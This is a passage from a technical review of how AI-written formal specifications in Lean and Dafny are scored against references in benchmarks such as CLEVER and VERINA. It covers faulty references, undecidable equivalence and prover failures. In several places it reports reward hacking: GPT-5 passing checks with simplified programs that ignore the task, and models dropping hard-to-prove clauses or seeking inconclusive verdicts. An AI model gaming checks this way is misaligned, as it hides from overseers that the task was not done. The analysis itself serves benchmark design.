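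The counts of valid specifications are probably slightly too high. A fresh instance of the model that wrote each specification also judged it, and may have misread the description in the same way. When Claude later wrote programs for its own specifications and tried to prove the programs correct, it sometimes found defects that the comparison had missed.

### What was wrong with the references

The table groups the errors by type. Five references contain two types of error, so the numbers add up to 85. The first eight types are mistakes in expressing an idea in Lean, and the last four are mistakes in the idea itself.

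| Error | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A condition on the input is asserted instead of assumed | 15 | Problem 49 requires the modulus to be positive *and* the result to be right, so no result will do when the modulus is 0 |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | Problem 45, the area of a triangle |
| "For all" includes invalid cases | 7 | Problem 67 requires two numbers of fruit even from a string that contains none |
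| Subtraction or division of natural numbers loses information | 4 | Problem 139 rounds down when it divides by a factorial |
| Lean supplies a default for a missing element | 4 | Problem 64 counts vowels, and an empty string gets the default first letter A |
| Mismatched types | 3 | Problem 100 requires a list to have length n even when n is negative |
| An "or" clause that is always true | 3 | Problem 12 does not enforce that the result is the longest string |
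| A "there exists" clause that is too easy to satisfy | 2 | Problem 34 accepts an empty list |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | Problem 94 selects the smallest prime instead of the largest |
| Missing requirement | 8 | Problem 138 asks for a sum of positive even numbers but allows 0 |
| Missing special case | 4 | Problem 104 treats 0 as a number without digits |
| Excessive requirement | 2 | Problem 71 allows too little rounding error |

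Of the 80 references, 48 contain at least one Lean mistake. These mistakes are easy to overlook because the specification still compiles, and a reader who knows what the author meant tends to read that meaning into it.

The most common mistake is writing "and" where "if" is meant. If P is a condition on the input and Q a requirement on the output, the author usually wants P → Q. P ∧ Q forbids every output when P is false, so no program can meet the specification.

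### The area of a triangle

Problem 45 gives the length of a side, a, and the height, h, and asks for the area. The last part of the reference is

`a = 0 → result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → (2 * result) / a = h)`

The reference was evidently meant to state two rules, one for a = 0 and one for every other a. But in Lean, ∧ binds more tightly than →, much as multiplication binds more tightly than addition, so everything after the first arrow applies only when a = 0. In that case the second rule, which begins with a ≠ 0, has no effect. The reference therefore requires the result to be 0 when the base is 0, and requires nothing for a real triangle. *Beyond Type-checking* points out that it accepts 999 as the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 3.

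GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a better specification for the same problem, which requires the result to be a × h / 2 when a and h are both at least 0. The table compares the outputs that each specification allows. The last column shows the reference with parentheses around its first rule. These parentheses make the reference equivalent to "the result is a × h / 2" for all numbers, including negative ones.

| Base | Height | Reference | Generated specification | Reference with parentheses |
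|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | anything | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | anything | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | anything | anything | −3 |

For base 2 and height 3, the generated specification is stricter than the reference. For base 0 and height −1, the reference is stricter, because it requires a result of 0 while the generated specification requires nothing when the height is negative. Neither specification implies the other, so both an equivalence test and a one-way test would reject the generated specification. The one-way test would reject it only because of inputs with a negative height, which no triangle can have.

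Adding the parentheses would not change the model's result. The corrected reference would still require particular answers for negative lengths, which the description does not mention. The generated specification would then be weaker than the reference, and both tests would still reject it. To evaluate the model fairly, someone has to repair the formula and also decide whether negative lengths are part of the task.

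### Tasks with several readings

For 13 problems, Sosso and colleagues found the reference sound but concluded that the description allows other readings. Three of them show how this happens:

- Problem 30 asks for the positive numbers in a list. The reference accepts them in any order, while the generated specifications require the original order.
- Problem 21 asks for a list of numbers to be rescaled so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. This is impossible if all the numbers are equal, and the description does not say what should happen then.
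- Problem 32 asks for a root of a polynomial. The reference accepts an approximate root within a fixed tolerance. Every specification that the models wrote required an exact one, since neither the description nor the examples mention approximation.

Problem 32 also shows that a natural reading may be impossible to implement. The program must return a rational number, but the only real root of x³ + 2 is irrational, so no program can return it exactly.

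The audit classified 142 differences across Claude's three runs. Just over half (73) concern the limits of the input, such as empty lists or negative numbers. Another 37 concern conditions on the output, such as its order, and only ten concern the meaning of the task itself.

It is not always clear whether a reference is wrong or reflects a different reading of the task. All three models reported a mismatch for only eight of the 13 problems, and GPT-5.4 classified five of the references as wrong. The audit is inconsistent about problem 27, where the program has to swap upper and lower case. The reference requires each output letter to have the opposite case but does not require it to be the same letter, so "b" could become "Q". The audit describes this as an uncommon but defensible reading in its discussion, but includes it among the 80 errors in its list of findings. It seems more accurate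 to call it an error.

### Asking for every reading

If a task does not show which reading the reference follows, a model could write a specification for each reading. In the third run, Claude tried this on the 105 problems where its guided specification had not been accepted. It wrote 290 specifications, at most four per problem, and proved only 15 of them, across 11 problems, equivalent to a reference.

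The 105 problems include all 81 with a defective reference or helper, so most of the failures don't show that Claude missed the right reading. The only two matches among those 81 were vacuous. A good specification could have succeeded on the other 24 problems. Claude matched nine of them, but it had already matched five in its first run, so the extra specifications gained only four problems.

On the 13 problems with several readings, none of Claude's candidates matched. One likely reason is that a task can leave several choices open, and the model has to guess all of them correctly. In problem 19, for example, the specifications differ in how they split the input into words, which inputs they allow and how they treat repeated words. Two options for each choice would give eight readings, twice as many as Claude could submit. For problem 32, Claude would have had to guess a numerical tolerance.

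Accepting any match out of several candidates would reward a model for covering many possibilities, even if it cannot tell which one the user wants.

### What a one-way test would change

In the first run, Claude's and Kimi's mismatched specifications were stronger than the reference more often than they were weaker, while GPT-5.4's were more often weaker. The table adds the stronger specifications, which a one-way test would accept, to those that had already passed. It leaves out mismatches where neither specification implied the other.

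| Model | Equivalent to the reference | Mismatches: stronger | Mismatches: weaker | Equivalent or stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 15 | 1 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 4 | 12 | 53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34 | 22 | 7 | 56 |

Kimi trails GPT-5.4 by 15 problems when the test is equivalence but would move slightly ahead under the one-way test, so the choice of test can change the ranking of models. Claude diagnosed the directions, which were not proved in Lean. Kimi's are the least stable. When both of its runs reported a mismatch on the same problem, the direction agreed in only 14 of 22 cases.

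The pattern also depends on the prompt. With guidance, Claude's mismatched specifications that were stronger than the reference rose only from 15 to 17, while those that were weaker rose from 1 to 8. A one-way test would have accepted 73 of Claude's specifications with guidance and 74 without it.

These totals exclude problems with wrong references, where the effect of a one-way test depends on the error. If the reference is only too weak, a correct specification is stronger and passes. For the triangle, "the result is a × h / 2", with no condition on a or h, would pass. If the reference describes a different task, a correct specification fails both the one-way test and the equivalence test. This happens in problem 94, where the reference selects the smallest prime.

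The worst case is a reference that no program can meet, like the one for problem 49. A generated specification is at least as strong as the reference only if every program that meets the specification also meets the reference. A one-way test for this would therefore accept only specifications that no program can meet.

### Why proving programs correct hides these errors

Most benchmarks for verified programs supply the specification and ask only for a program and a proof. A good model may fail to find a proof when the specification is wrong, but the audit suggests that this exposes only about half of the errors. When the agents wrote programs for the references and tried to prove the programs correct, Claude reported an error in 44 of the 81 defective entries, GPT-5.4 in 41 and Kimi in 39.

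The proof succeeded in many of the remaining cases. Claude proved a program correct for 34 of the 81, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi for 24. The model has access to the reference when it writes the program, so it can write one that satisfies the reference even if the description requires something else. For problem 94, a program that uses the smallest prime would satisfy the reference.

If the reference is too weak, a program that does the task correctly can still meet it. A program that returns a × h / 2 meets the broken triangle reference, and the proof gives no sign that a program returning 0 for every triangle would meet it too. Sosso and colleagues looked at 17 entries whose type of error normally weakens a reference. Claude proved programs correct for 13 of them, compared with 21 of the other 64. Only a reference that no program can meet is sure to prevent a proof.

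Comparing a generated specification with the reference is a more sensitive check because the model writes its version before it sees the reference. A benchmark that supplies its specifications to the model lacks this check, and a high score on it is little evidence that the specifications are right.

### Errors in VERINA and other benchmarks

Random testing provides separate evidence of errors in the references. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* applied it to CLEVER and VERINA. For each benchmark test case, the method checks that the reference accepts the input and the correct output, then looks for a second output that the reference also accepts. It tries random values and small changes to the correct output, such as flipping a Boolean, altering a number slightly or deleting a list element.

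For CLEVER, this test found 17 suspect specifications and one faulty program. Fourteen of the 17 are also among the audit's 80 errors. Two others, problems 29 and 30, are among the 13 with several readings. The test flags them because it allows only one correct output, while their references accept the right elements in any order. The audit counts the reference for the last one, problem 96, as sound, but GPT-5.4 also flagged it, so the audit may have missed an error.

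The testing found far fewer errors than the audit, partly because it depends on the inputs in the test suite. Ordinary tests don't include a fruit puzzle with no fruit or a modulus of 0. Testing is also much better at finding specifications that accept too much than ones that no program can meet. It classed 16 of the 17 as too weak.

Testing found 13 faulty references in VERINA, and comparison with generated specifications found three more. Of these 16, 12 are too weak and four are wrong in some other way. The VERINA team acknowledged and addressed 15 of them and was still reviewing the last. In an earlier experiment by Sosso and colleagues, agents tried to prove VERINA's own programs correct, which revealed six faulty entries. In two of those, the fault was in the program rather than the specification.

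Comparing the generated specifications with the references allows a rough contrast with CLEVER. Of the 188 specifications that LeetProof wrote for VERINA, 38 did not match the reference. The table gives the reasons.

| Reason for the difference | Specifications |
|---|---|
| The reference is wrong | 16 |
| The preconditions differ, but both are reasonable | 14 |
| The description is ambiguous | 3 |
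| The generated specification makes an arbitrary choice, such as how to break a tie | 2 |
| The generated specification is wrong | 3 |

About 9% of VERINA's references are wrong, compared with half of CLEVER's. The two studies used different models and judges, but a gap this large is probably real. VERINA's negative tests would have exposed the triangle reference, and CLEVER's deliberately indirect style probably added to its errors.

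Collections of mathematical theorems in Lean have similar defects. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five such benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and obtained 4,833 warnings. Most warnings only mark a place where a mistake is likely, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor is not 0. (In Lean, 2 divided by 0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0.) In 398 cases, a checker confirmed a defect, for example by finding values that make the supposed theorem false. Neither number is an error rate, because the totals include several versions of the same benchmark, and half of the confirmed defects are axioms in a single benchmark.

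Such defects can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems that were impossible to prove as stated and corrected them. Two provers that had solved none of the uncorrected versions then solved three and two of the corrected ones. Statements that are too weak raise scores because they are easier to prove than the original theorem. A benchmark with both kinds of error may have a plausible but nearly meaningless average score.

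### Better references and clearer descriptions

The most direct response is to repair the references, which CLEVER's creators are doing. This would probably make a large difference. In its first two runs, Claude matched 61 of the 80 sound references (76%), compared with 62 of all 161 (39%). Claude also wrote valid specifications for 77 of those 80 problems, so it would still fail about a fifth of the problems only because it chose a different reading of the task.

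Authors can also check their references before publishing them. Sosso and colleagues recommend routinely combining random testing with review by an AI agent. Automatic checkers like those of Ammanamanchi and colleagues take little compute and find arithmetic traps, but none of the seven detects missing parentheses, so they would probably miss the error in the triangle reference, which a single test with the output 999 would catch.

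Language models can look for errors of meaning, but they raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for six kinds of error in 92 theorem statements, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were right. The agents in the CLEVER audit did much better, perhaps because they had to write their own specification, attempt a proof and support any reported error with an argument. A generated specification may currently be more useful for testing the reference than the reference is for testing a generated specification.

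Measures of resemblance are a poor substitute for either method. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) translated tests from real Python projects into Lean theorems and scored how much of each test's structure the translation preserved. One translation scored 0.75, above the median of 0.65, although it misstates the property. In the Python program, a new alert replaces an older one with the same key, but the Lean version appends every alert to a list and never removes any.

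A clearer description may help when a task has several readings. Sosso and colleagues suggest more precise wording, hints about the formal version (such as the types to use), or a language model that keeps pointing out ambiguities until none remain. With VERINA's longer descriptions, only three of the 38 differences above come from ambiguous wording, but 14 come from preconditions on which two careful writers could reasonably disagree. Longer descriptions therefore do not resolve every difference, and the guided prompt showed that examples do not either.

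Task descriptions can also be too detailed. A description that defines how to handle every unusual input is already close to a specification, and translating it into Lean doesn't show that a model can work out what a user wants from an ordinary request.

### A score without a reference

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, avoid the problem of wrong references by not using any. The model writes a Dafny program and its specification, and Dafny compares the two with each other. If f is the program and (P̂, Q̂) is its specification, the model earns the *equivalence score* if Dafny can prove both of these:

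- P̂(x) → Q̂(x, f(x)), for every input x;
- P̂(x) ∧ Q̂(x, y) → y = f(x), for every input x and output y.

The first is ordinary verification. For the second, a script assumes that an arbitrary output satisfies the specification, then uses Dafny to try to prove that it equals the program's output. Suppose a program returns the larger of two numbers a and b, but its postcondition only requires the result to be at least a. For a = 1 and b = 2, the program returns 2 but the specification also allows 7, so the second proof fails.

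Together, the two conditions mean that the program is correct and that its specification allows exactly one output for every permitted input. This makes the score a useful test of existing references. The triangle reference would fail because it allows both 999 and 3 for base 2 and height 3. Zeng and colleagues applied the score to 50 expert-written programs from the DafnySynthesis collection. An earlier review had found faulty specifications in 10% of these programs, and they used the score to find another nine with an ambiguous specification or an error in the code. They could repair only eight of the 14.

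Across all of DafnySynthesis, 76% of the examples earn the score, compared with 61% in Clover's collection and 43% in the larger DafnyBench. An example can fail without being faulty, either because Dafny could not prove something true or because a good specification allows several answers. If the task is to return any integer greater than x, the natural postcondition y > x cannot earn the score, but y = x + 1 can. The score therefore pushes models towards arbitrary choices that the task does not require.

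Checking without a reference doesn't require people to write specifications by hand, so the benchmark can be much larger. It has 2,389 problems, mostly from LeetCode. The researchers tested models from 2025 on new problems that Claude had composed by combining topics. With four attempts per problem, Claude Sonnet 4 produced Dafny code with correct syntax for 74% of them. GPT-5 had the highest equivalence score, 2.65%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had solved 76% of the much easier problems from Clover. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the low scores now matter less than how GPT-5 achieved its few successes.

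Many of GPT-5's successful answers were simplified programs that did not do what the problem asked. This was predictable because neither of the two conditions depends on the task. A program that always returns 0 satisfies both with the postcondition "the result is 0". Any program would also satisfy the conditions as stated if its precondition were always false, since both implications would then hold trivially.

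Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step: a language model translates the specification back into ordinary language, and the user confirms that it matches the request. In their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 took the user's place. The translation is not fully reliable either. When they tested Grok 4 as the translator, Claude judged 83% of its translations successful. The judge also has to decide which readings of the request to allow. For GPT-5.6 Sol's triangle specification, it would have to decide whether "the area, provided that neither length is negative" is what somebody meant by "the area".

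## When no proof of equivalence can be found

A search for an equivalence proof can fail because the two specifications differ, because they are equivalent but the prover did not find a proof, or because the answer depends on mathematics that nobody has worked out. In each case the evaluator sees only that the prover has stopped without a proof. Most evaluators then record a failure, which is fair only if the specifications differ.

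### Why no procedure settles every comparison

Let Q be a postcondition that some program meets, such as "the result is 0". Let S be a statement about whole numbers that mentions neither the input nor the output, such as "there are infinitely many primes". We can compare Q with the postcondition "Q and S".

- If S is true, adding it changes nothing, so the two postconditions are equivalent.
- If S is false, "Q and S" forbids every output. Some program meets Q and none meets "Q and S", so they are not equivalent.

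The two are therefore equivalent exactly when S is true, so a procedure that always judged equivalence correctly would also decide whether each such S is true. No such procedure can exist, because Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops, and "this program eventually stops" can be rewritten as a statement about whole numbers. Testing in only one direction is no easier, because Q is at least as strong as "Q and S" exactly when S is true.

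Even unlimited time would not always be enough to determine whether two specifications are equivalent. An evaluator could check all possible Lean proofs in order of length and would eventually find a proof that the specifications are equivalent, or that they are not, if either exists. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, if Lean's logic is consistent, there are statements that Lean can neither prove nor refute. If a specification contains such a statement and equivalence depends on whether it is true, the search never ends.

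This argument doesn't show that hard cases are common. Nobody would add an unrelated conjecture to the specification of an array maximum. However, CLEVER has two tasks where an open conjecture comes up naturally.

### Fibonacci primes and the Collatz conjecture

Problem 39 asks for the nth prime number in the Fibonacci sequence. The first five are 2, 3, 5, 13 and 89. A proof that a program is correct for every n would also prove the conjecture that the sequence contains infinitely many primes, so correctness can't be proved while that conjecture remains open. The sample program from Thakur and colleagues searches until it has found enough primes, and it has a `sorry` where Lean requires a proof that the search ends.

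Whether the conjecture blocks the equivalence proof depends on what the model wrote. The reference requires the result to be a Fibonacci prime and requires that there is exactly one set of n − 1 smaller Fibonacci primes. If m Fibonacci primes are smaller than the result, there is exactly one such set when n − 1 = m, which is the intended case, and also when n − 1 = 0, where the only such set is the empty set. For n = 1 the reference therefore accepts any Fibonacci prime, which is the error Sosso and colleagues report.

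A model might write "the result is a Fibonacci prime, and either n = 1 or exactly n − 1 Fibonacci primes are smaller". This specification has the same mistake as the reference, and a prover can show that the two are equivalent by counting subsets, without knowing how many Fibonacci primes there are.

Now suppose the model writes a correct specification, without the exception for n = 1. CLEVER's theorem is that the same programs meet both specifications on all inputs.

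- If there are infinitely many Fibonacci primes, the theorem is false. A program that returns 3 for n = 1 and the right answer for every other n meets the reference but not the correct specification.
- If there are only finitely many, say N, the theorem is true. Neither specification allows any output for n = N + 1, so no program meets either, and the equivalence is vacuous.

So the theorem is true if and only if the conjecture is false. While the conjecture is open, nobody can prove or refute the theorem, even though the two specifications disagree at n = 1. The reference allows 3 there and the correct specification does not, which would be enough to refute the pointwise form of the theorem.

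We can also construct a pair of specifications that are equivalent exactly if the conjecture is true. Suppose the task is to say whether any Fibonacci prime is larger than n. One specification follows the description and requires the result "true" if there is a larger one and "false" otherwise. The other requires "true" for every n. They agree on all inputs exactly if there are infinitely many Fibonacci primes. This is like the earlier example of sums of four squares, except that nobody has proved the conjecture. Both specifications are satisfiable either way, though we don't know which program satisfies the first. If there is a largest Fibonacci prime, a program that answers "true" below it and "false" from there on does. Otherwise, a program that always answers "true" does.

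| Statement | When it is true |
|---|---|
| Some program meets the reference for problem 39 | if there are infinitely many Fibonacci primes |
| A specification with the same mistake is equivalent to the reference | always, and provable today |
| A correct specification is equivalent to the reference, in CLEVER's form | if there are only finitely many |
| "Say whether a larger Fibonacci prime exists" is equivalent to "always say true" | if there are infinitely many |

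Problem 123 involves the Collatz sequence, which starts from any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. The Collatz conjecture is that the sequence always reaches 1. The original Python exercise is to find the odd numbers in the sequence. A Lean program that follows the sequence until it reaches 1 needs a proof that it always gets there, which is the conjecture itself. A program limited to 1,000 steps always stops, but it fails on some inputs, such as 2 to the power of 1,001, which takes 1,001 halvings to reach 1.

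Here too, the conjecture blocks the correctness proof. Sosso and colleagues judged the reference specification for problem 123 sound, so they kept the problem when scoring specifications and excluded it only when scoring programs. A model whose specification describes the sequence much as the reference does should be able to prove the two specifications equivalent without knowing whether the sequence always reaches 1.

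Both conjectures appear to be open still. ProofAtlas, a website for formal proofs produced largely by AI agents, lists a result on the Collatz sequence by Lech Mazur, in a version dated September 2026. It shows that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, and the site notes that the full conjecture remains open. For Fibonacci primes, the 2026 audit describes the question as open. (Yao and colleagues' later correctness proofs for all 161 CLEVER problems presumably used versions of these two that avoid the conjectures.)

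Benchmark authors can avoid the difficulty by including a limit in the task. Thakur and colleagues suggest "fuel", a bound on how many steps a computation may take. For instance, a program could receive a limit k and look for the nth Fibonacci prime among the first k Fibonacci numbers, reporting failure if they include fewer than n primes. A finite computation can then answer every question about a single input.

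### Searches that missed an apparent equivalence

Open conjectures are rare in programming tasks. Much more often, a proof exists but the prover fails to find it. *Beyond Type-checking* gives two examples, both using BEq+, the automatic method that tries a few fixed proof strategies in each direction.

In one, the task is to remove duplicates from a list of integers and return the rest in ascending order. The reference requires the result to be a rearrangement of the input without its duplicates, in an order that never decreases. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification requires the result to have no duplicates, to be strictly increasing and to have the same members as the input. BEq+ found no proof of equivalence, although the argument is short:

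- *From the reference to the generated specification.* Removing duplicates doesn't change which numbers are in the list, and neither does rearranging it. A list that never decreases and has no duplicates is strictly increasing.
- *From the generated specification to the reference.* The result and the input without its duplicates have the same members, and neither contains a number twice. Each is therefore a rearrangement of the other.

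These steps need several facts about lists, and a fixed strategy has to hit on the right combination.

The tests did no better on this example, because Lean could not find a way to evaluate the formula. With no results, the software recorded zero of the five correct outputs as accepted and zero of the 15 wrong ones as rejected. The second zero is misleading, since the specification's clause against duplicates forbids one of the wrong outputs, [2, 2, 5].

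The other example is CLEVER's integer addition problem, for which a short equivalence proof exists, as shown earlier. It is less clear what BEq+ was comparing here. *Beyond Type-checking* prints the reference with "implies" where CLEVER's own data have "and". The printed version requires only that there is some number r such that, *if* the program returns r, then r is the right answer. Any r that the program does not return satisfies this, so every program passes. If BEq+ received this version, the specifications were not equivalent and there was no proof to find. The "implies" may just be a misprint, but we can't tell from "no proof found" alone.

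How often a search misses a true statement depends heavily on the prover. In a preliminary experiment, Sosso and colleagues gave several provers the correctness theorems for 183 VERINA tasks that they considered free of errors. Numina-Lean-Agent, an agent built on Claude Code, proved 159, Aristotle proved 132, the specialised model Kimina-Prover proved 34, and Lean's built-in tactic `grind` proved 33. The provers did not all get the same number of attempts, and these were correctness theorems rather than equivalences. Still, an evaluator that relied on `grind` would have missed more than four fifths of these apparently true statements.

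### Quantifiers and multiplication in SMT solvers

Dafny's solver has its own typical ways of missing a proof. Many of them involve quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there exists".

Solvers such as Z3 mostly handle "for every i" by trying particular values of i, which they pick from expressions already in the problem. If `s[3]` appears somewhere, the solver may try i = 3. This can fail even when two specifications are equivalent. For example, one may define a sorted list by comparing neighbours, s[i] ≤ s[i + 1], and another by comparing all pairs, s[i] ≤ s[j] whenever i < j. To get from neighbours to pairs, the solver has to chain together an unknown number of comparisons, one for each step from i to j. Trying i = 3 introduces `s[4]`, which leads the solver to try i = 4, which introduces `s[5]`, and so on until time runs out. A verifier can use stricter rules about which values to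 try, but then the solver may stop early and return "unknown". A person would use induction on the distance between i and j, but a solver generally doesn't invent an induction by itself.

Multiplication can also keep a solver from finding a proof. An algorithm can always decide a formula about integers that only adds, compares and multiplies by fixed numbers, but no algorithm can decide every formula that multiplies unknown integers together. Take the integer square root r of a natural number N. One specification requires that r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². Another requires that r² ≤ N and that every natural number k with k² ≤ N is at most r. To derive the statement about k from the first specification, the solver has to use the fact that if k is at least r + 1, then k² is at least (r + 1)². This is obvious to a person. Z3 may well manage it too, but isn't guaranteed to, because it combines a quantifier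 with products of unknowns.

Both problems appear as timeouts under a fixed time limit. A scoring script that leaves the proof empty cannot supply the missing induction or the fact about squares.

### What a proof attempt costs

Agents can add the missing steps themselves, but they take longer and cost more. The table shows how long proof attempts took in the CLEVER audit by Sosso and colleagues, with equivalence and correctness proofs combined.

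| Model | Median time | Time limit | Attempts that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.7 minutes | 1 hour | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6 minutes | 1 hour | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 minutes | 4 hours | 9.6% |

Kimi was slower partly because it ran on a local cluster, where each turn took a median of 27 seconds, compared with 12 for Claude and 7 for GPT-5.4. Running Lean and other tools took at most a fifth of the time. Most of the rest was spent generating the models' output, so faster proof checking would save little time.

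Only Claude's runs have recorded costs. Proof attempts cost a median of $1.17 and an average of $2.26, while writing a specification or a program cost a median of $0.25. Attempts that ran out of time cost about $11 each. They were rare, but by these figures they account for roughly a seventh of the money spent on proofs.

Trying to prove all 161 equivalences costs about $360, at an average of $2.26 each, which is reasonable for a benchmark but too expensive for training. The *Re:Form* run described earlier scored roughly 720,000 specifications, which would cost about $1.6 million at the same price. Cheaper models would reduce this, but probably not to the cost of an automatic Dafny check.

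For strong agents on short tasks, failed searches are now a much smaller problem than real differences between specifications. In Claude's first run, only four searches ran out of time, while Claude reported 98 differences. Lean did not check those reports, and an agent that can't find a proof might wrongly conclude that none exists, but most of the 98 involve reference specifications that CLEVER's creators agree are wrong.

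Failed searches may matter more for the other two models. In their first runs, GPT-5.4 left 112 specifications unproved and Kimi left 127. Each model found no fault in 87 of its unproved specifications. The remaining 25 for GPT-5.4 and 40 for Kimi are a mixture of faulty specifications and failed searches. Across all the audit's proof tasks, including those for programs, Claude failed or ran out of time in 3% of attempts, GPT-5.4 in 7% and Kimi in 21%. GPT-5.4 never reached the time limit, so all its failures came from stopping early, and counting only timeouts would have missed them.

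All of these tasks involve a single short function. Specifications for larger programs have more clauses and need longer proofs, so failed proof searches could easily become the main problem again.

### Scoring a failed search as zero

If an evaluator scores every unproved equivalence as zero, a system's score is the share of its specifications that are equivalent to the reference, multiplied by the share of those equivalences that the prover can prove. Suppose one system writes equivalent specifications for 80% of tasks, but in an elaborate style for which the prover finds only half of the proofs. Another writes equivalent specifications for 60% of tasks, in a plain style for which the prover finds 90% of the proofs. The first system scores 40% and the second 54%, even though the first writes more equivalent specifications.

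If the prover does equally well on every system's specifications, the scores are wrong but the ranking is still correct. That is a strong assumption in CLEVER, where each model has to prove its own equivalences. A model that writes better specifications but worse proofs can score lower. Scores can also rise over time because provers have improved, even if specifications have not.

The effect on training is probably worse, because the model adapts to the errors. The training algorithm used in *Re:Form* and SpecRL reinforces answers that score above the average for their task. Suppose a model writes four specifications, three of them equivalent to the reference, and the solver proves only one of the three. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Training then reinforces the proved specification and discourages the other three equally, although two of them are correct. If the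 solver proves none of the four, the model learns nothing from them, so tasks with difficult proofs contribute little to training, however good the model's answers are.

Over many tasks, this favours specifications whose equivalence is easy to prove, and the easiest are those worded like the reference. If the two texts are identical, the proof is trivial, and each difference in wording can add a step. In *Beyond Type-checking*, BEq+ did succeed on an integer square root task, where the model's specification and the reference both used r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². The model can't see the reference during training, but it can learn conventions that references share, such as whether they compare neighbours or all pairs.

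Sharing a style with the references is harmless in itself, but a model may learn to avoid a clearer formulation just because the solver can't prove it equivalent to the reference. If the references tend to omit a certain kind of clause, the model may learn to omit it too. The evidence for these effects is mostly indirect. *Re:Form* found that models rewarded only for verification dropped clauses that were hard to prove, and a reward for provable equivalence creates a similar incentive.

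The wording of a specification seems to matter much less when the prover is strong. The guided prompt in the CLEVER audit prescribed a format for specifications and recommended describing how input and output are related, but Claude proved no more equivalences with that prompt than without it.

### Counterexamples, inconclusive verdicts and judges

A search for counterexamples is the most useful addition to a proof search. An input and output that one specification allows and the other forbids show that the two differ, and anyone can check them. The search often takes little compute. For the version of `Largest` without the membership clause, the list [0] with output 1 is a counterexample.

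A counterexample of this kind does not always refute CLEVER's theorem, which is about whole programs. The earlier argument about changing a program's answer on one input works only if some program meets the specification that allows the output. The disagreement at n = 1 in problem 39 therefore does not settle whether the theorem holds.

Searching for counterexamples also requires a way to evaluate both specifications on particular values, which Lean lacked for the list without duplicates. And if the specifications are equivalent, the search finds nothing, however long it runs.

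The remaining cases need a separate verdict of "inconclusive", which turns a single score into a range. In Claude's first run, 59 equivalences were proved and four were undecided, so the score is between 59 and 63 out of 161, or 37% to 39%, if we trust the 98 reported differences. The range is much wider for the tests in *Beyond Type-checking*. Of 756 results, 185 were passes, and none of the others established a fault, mostly because the evaluation software had failed. The share of good specifications could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 100%, so reporting only the 24% would be misleading.

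If a percentage leaves out the inconclusive cases, each system's score covers a different set of tasks. The same study compared four ways of prompting GPT-5.6 Sol by how closely their specifications resembled the references. The similarity measure worked on between 46 and 150 of the 189 VERINA tasks, depending on the method. VERINA's own prompting method came second when each average used all the available scores, but last on the 32 tasks where all four methods had a score. These 32 tasks aren't representative either, so it seems best to report the number of inconclusive cases alongside any score.

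In training, ignoring inconclusive results would avoid penalising the model for correct specifications that the solver can't handle. But the model could then also avoid a penalty when its specification might be wrong, by adding a quantifier over all possible lists so that the checker reaches no verdict. A small reward for inconclusive results, below the average for the task, might be a reasonable compromise, though it would need testing.

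When equivalence can't be proved, Sosso and colleagues recommend combining AI judges with random tests, as they do for checking references. They also suggest having the model write a program and prove it correct against its own specification. This exposed six faults in Claude's specifications from the simple prompt and one in those from the guided prompt.

They measured how consistent such judges are with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The three models agreed with one another at 0.72 to 0.81 on whether a reference was wrong. Agreement fell to between 0.39 and 0.61 on the complete outcome, which also distinguishes different readings, faults in the model's own specification and failed proofs. Judges therefore seem fairly dependable at spotting a faulty reference, but less so at explaining why a comparison failed.

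A judge that only assigns a grade provides weaker evidence. In *Beyond Type-checking*, the language-model judge LeanScorer gave plain prompting its highest average score on VERINA (0.755), even though 28 of that method's 189 specifications did not compile, more than for any other method. If a judge also names an input and an output on which the specifications differ, as the agents in the audit typically did, a test can often confirm the difference without anyone having to trust the judge.

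These checks could run in order of how much compute they need: tests on every specification, an automatic proof search on those that pass, and an agent only on those still undecided. A training run could stop after the automatic search and send just a sample to an agent, to estimate how many correct specifications it is rejecting. None of these checks would settle whether "say whether a larger Fibonacci prime exists" is equivalent to "always say true", which depends on the open conjecture that there are infinitely many Fibonacci primes. Every test that finishes will pass, and a competent judge will recognise the conjecture, so the verdict has to remain inconclusive until somebody proves or refutes it.
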